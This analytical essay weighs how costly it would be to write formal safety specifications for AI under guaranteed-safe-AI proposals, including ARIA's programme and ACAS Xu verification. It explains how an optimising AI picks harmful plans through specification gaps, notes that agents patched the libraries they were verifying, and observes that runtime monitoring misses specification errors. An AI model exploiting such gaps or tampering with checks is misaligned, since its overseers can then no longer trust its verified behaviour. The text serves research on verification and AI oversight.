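Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of such proposals with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If *W* is the set of world models that the developers consider possible, one form of the guarantee is

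P(the AI violates the specification in *w*) ≤ ε, for every *w* in *W*.

People have to supply the specification, the world models and the number ε, which sets the acceptable level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose ε through collective deliberation. The world models should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The seL4 proof also depends on assumptions about its environment, but these only need to cover a processor, a compiler and a little unverified code.

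Dalrymple and colleagues ranked ways of producing the specification by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | Specification | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | Intuitive judgements of the system's safety | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | Natural language | People write it, and a black-box AI interprets it |
| 3 | Formal, for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | People, by hand |
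| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | People and machine learning |
| 5 | Formal, built from many parts | AI writes the parts, and people audit all of them |
| 6 | Formal and comprehensive | People, by hand, with "substantial effort" |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Left open |

They gave no length or cost for any level, and their sample specifications vary in how close they are to formal statements. For self-driving cars, they suggested a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority. For an AI that manages the climate, the specification is to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy, and somebody would still have to define "stable" and "healthy".

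In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) divided the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They wanted humans to keep control of the specification, with advanced AI helping to make sure it covers everything people want. They called the code and the proof "the two really hard steps" and cited seL4 as an example of the effort involved.

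They put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and began with easier ones. One was that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they considered "quite easy" to specify. That is probably optimistic, judging by Tokeneer, another access-control system, whose specification ran to 117 pages without fully expressing the rule for unlocking the door. A one-line rule about logins is easy to write, but defining "access" and "valid credentials" for a real machine takes much longer.

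Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme that Dalrymple first led. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check the output of other AI systems. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes an £18 million award for the machine learning and a search for teams to apply the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

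In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, Ammann explains that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

In this plan, people and AI systems write specifications together, and people audit them. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the search for proofs. The thesis sets no target for the length of a specification. The figures from software apply fairly directly to cybersecurity, where ARIA is starting, but they are a much weaker guide to open-ended objectives.

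### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

Formal specifications of learned systems exist, but the best-known example is short. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 networks of 300 nodes each to replace it, which took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the instruction with the lowest score.

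The team's solver, Reluplex, searched for inputs that would violate ten properties:

| | Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
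| 4 | Other aircraft directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| 5 | Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Other aircraft sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous instruction "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
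| 9 | Other aircraft nearby, previous instruction "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Other aircraft far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The ten properties would fit on two pages if written out in full, with about 80 numerical limits on the inputs and ten conditions on the outputs. Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 found a violation and 5 ran out of time.

Property 2 accounts for 35 of the violations. Katz and colleagues reported that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction even when the other aircraft is far away. The mistake was therefore in the property. It was discovered because the solver produced counterexamples and somebody knew the system well enough to judge them. The violation of property 8 was a real fault in a network, which disagreed with the original table.

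Each of the ten properties concerns a single instruction, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of instructions and on how the aircraft move. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that a specification needs a world model if it covers outcomes but not if it covers only a system's outputs. Five years after Reluplex, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked the outcomes, with the networks issuing one instruction after another as an encounter unfolds, and found the networks unsafe. Proving all ten properties would not have ruled this out.

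Researchers now work with much larger networks. The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) include networks with up to 68 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But the largest networks, which generate images, have only five effective inputs. The benchmarks on controller stability and control-system certificates use networks with 275 to about 4,000 parameters.

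The competition's table gives the sizes of networks and inputs, but not of specifications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition also compared tools by scalability and speed. Because the field tracks its progress this way, it is hard to name the largest specification anyone has proved for a learned system.

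### Four premises

Using the figures from software to estimate the cost of an AI objective requires four premises:

1. Writing the objective is the same kind of task as specifying software.
2. Somebody can estimate how long it will be.
3. The effort per line stays within the range that software projects have recorded.
4. Mistakes come to light before they cause serious harm.

If all four hold, the figures are encouraging. Drafting seL4's abstract specification took 1.6% of the effort behind its correctness proof, and drafting Tokeneer's specification took 12% of that project's effort. AI has since made proof, which took the largest share of seL4's effort, much cheaper. At seL4's drafting rate, an objective ten times as long as seL4's abstract specification would take 40 person-months to write, which a large AI company could easily afford.

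Each premise is also open to doubt. An AI objective has no agreed text to start from, and the system it applies to acts in an open environment. The system may search for whatever the specification fails to forbid.

### What would the authors work from?

The short drafting times in software depended on earlier decisions about what the software should do, which specification writers could find in a prototype, a written standard or a running system. People writing an objective for an AI have no such source to work from.

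Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust version of this rule needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but checking whether the AI follows it requires a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Traffic law also has vague terms, such as "safe distance", but legislatures and courts have the authority to settle what they mean.

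Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to their approach. This is a reasonable defence of their research, but writing the statement still takes just as much work.

The suggestion to specify the whole system instead of its parts is more helpful. A car's developers can require it to avoid collisions without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This makes the task more like ordinary engineering wherever safety has a physical definition. It helps less with a chatbot, because the harm depends on what people do with its answers.

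### Can a model of the world be good enough?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) described Andrew Dickson's and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's critiques of the proposals as the two most substantive. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

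Hatfield-Dodds's talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes biological modelling of this kind as "wildly past the state of the art". Similar doubts predate the proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof about a real-world AI might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories.

Ammann replied that a world model has to be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true, but does not have to be exact. For example, a model might include only the statement that a temperature stays below 50. This can be true without anyone knowing the exact temperature, and a proof based on it covers every value below 50. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour in the same way. The verifier would check the specification against every behaviour in a set, without predicting which one will occur.

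This works well when people know where the limits are. A carmaker can assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the proof holds as long as that is true. Such limits are much harder to set for persuasion. If the set of behaviours includes someone who follows any suggestion, almost every useful answer from a chatbot will fail the check, but if it leaves such people out, the guarantee doesn't cover those most at risk. One commenter on Ammann's post asked for a sketch of a sound model of human psychology, or of a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it.

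Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, called the whole agenda "vaporware", and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter considered this unfair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old, and ARIA and others were already funding projects that could serve as tests. ARIA later decided to focus on cybersecurity, so its first results will provide little evidence about models of people or biology.

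A world model can also be uncertain, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how this weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of *n* steps, a proved property holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

If the chance of error at each step is one in 1,000, this lower limit falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% for that many steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting an AI operate only for a limited time before it has to pass verification again, which reduces *n*.

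### Length and effort

The size of a program helps predict the size of its specification, as the seL4 data showed, but the size of an AI system doesn't help predict the length of its objective. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 13,500 nodes in total, and the same ten properties could apply to networks a thousand times larger. The length of an objective depends instead on how many kinds of harm people want to exclude and how much of the world they must describe to define those harms.

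The description of the world could easily be the longer part of the specification, as it was for IronFleet. An AI that gives medical advice or runs a power grid has a much larger environment than IronFleet's two systems. A figure such as 100,000 lines can therefore illustrate how the effort grows, but nobody has derived it from an actual AI objective.

Even if the length were known, the effort would still be uncertain, because the rates recorded for software differ by a factor of 18 between seL4's abstract specification and TCP/IP. The slower TCP/IP rate better reflects the total effort because it covers more than drafting. But neither project had to get the public to agree on an acceptable level of risk. In Ammann's programme, this is a separate research problem that draws on economics, psychology and the theory of collective choice. There are no figures from software projects for this work.

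The relative difficulty of specification, coding and proof has also changed since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. AI agents can now do much of the coding and proof that they considered hard, so specification's small share of past budgets is a poor guide to its share of future ones.

### A system that searches for gaps

A gap in an ordinary program's specification often does no harm. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice, but its programmers wanted the program to work, so they had no reason to exploit the gap.

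An AI system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal may behave differently. Suppose a specification permits a vast number of plans, and one in a million is harmful in a way that its authors overlooked. A system that picks a permitted plan at random will almost never pick a harmful one. Now suppose that the harmful plans also score highest on the system's task. If the system compares ten million random permitted plans and picks the best, the probability that it picks a harmful one is

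1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᵏ, with *k* = 10,000,000,

which is more than 99.99%. The specification is the same in both cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that works well under normal conditions can stop working once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning. Anthropic and Theorem already had to guard against a simple version of this by penalising agents for patching the libraries they were verifying.

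Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. The specification then works as a limit rather than something the AI tries to maximise. But the AI still has a task to perform, and if the best way to do it falls within a gap in the specification, the limit won't prevent it. Another option is to forbid much more than necessary, for example by requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. That leaves fewer gaps but also rules out many useful actions.

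Specification mistakes also have to be found before they cause harm. The mistake in property 2 of ACAS Xu was found before the networks were in use, but a false statement about registers remained in CompCert for about 12 years. That delay harmed nobody. With a powerful AI system, the first sign of a specification error could be the harm itself, and people might not be able to undo it.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup system if observations no longer fit the world model. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but went too far in adding that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The guarantee applies only relative to the world model, and monitoring tests whether that model still fits. However, this kind of monitoring cannot detect a mistake in the specification. If the model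 correctly predicts a harmful effect and the specification permits it, the observations will fit the model and the backup system will not take over.

### Specifying less

Advocates of the proposals often reply to these objections by narrowing the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that refuse to make dangerous sequences. In the discussion of Ammann's post, Omohundro explained that nobody has to predict which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board could approve a list *L* of safe sequences, and the machine would have to satisfy

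□(*make*(*s*) → *s* ∈ *L*).

In words, the machine never makes a sequence *s* that is not on the list.

This formula fits on one line and needs no model of the human body, so it avoids Dickson's objection. It is also much less ambitious than the example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote. In that example, the world model describes how molecular structures cause disease, and the AI has to show that the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit. With the list, the board does this work outside the formal specification, and researchers have to wait for its approval before they can make anything new. The formula also doesn't cover what a buyer might do with two approved fragments. Omohundro's rule is a good example of a level 3 specification, but the small effort needed to write it is weak evidence about the effort needed for level 6.

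Other narrow constraints include AI chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a set time, or can be switched off remotely. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these would be worth having even if the more ambitious plans fail. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI could be used only where a proof is possible. The answer also matters for cost, because a company has little reason to pay for a specification that rules out most of what it wants to sell.

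### Sharing the cost

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that developers could reuse specifications. A company has to repeat its safety tests for each new AI system, but one specification could apply to many systems at a much lower additional cost. If 50 AI systems shared a specification of 100,000 lines, written at the TCP/IP project's rate, writing it would take less than three person-years per system.

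The software examples support this part of the argument well, since Arm's processor specification and the generic property behind the library proofs both had many users. But every system that relies on a shared specification also inherits its unnoticed mistakes.

Reusing a specification for a new purpose can also take a lot of work, as the seL4 team found when it adapted its specification for the confidentiality proof. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that the right specification depends on where and how people use the system. A rulebook for motorway driving could serve many carmakers, but it would contribute little to a specification for a household robot.

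### Letting AI write the draft

AI could draft specifications that people find too long to write. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon transform modelling and specification. Omohundro replied in early 2025 that the newest models would make both proof and translation into formal language widely available. Progress on proof has been as fast as Omohundro expected. Results for specification are mixed so far. AI has done much better at formalising a running program, CPython, than at writing TLA+ from English descriptions. Writing an AI objective is more like working from English, because no running program already does what people want.

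Drafts can still be useful if people can examine them well. Ammann's programme is developing tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI look for situations where two candidate specifications conflict. Given two definitions of a safe distance between cars, for example, it might find the case where the car in front can brake harder than the one behind. A reviewer could decide what should happen in that case without studying either formula in full. This doesn't help with situations that neither draft accounts for, and if two reviewers disagree about the right answer, somebody needs the authority to choose.
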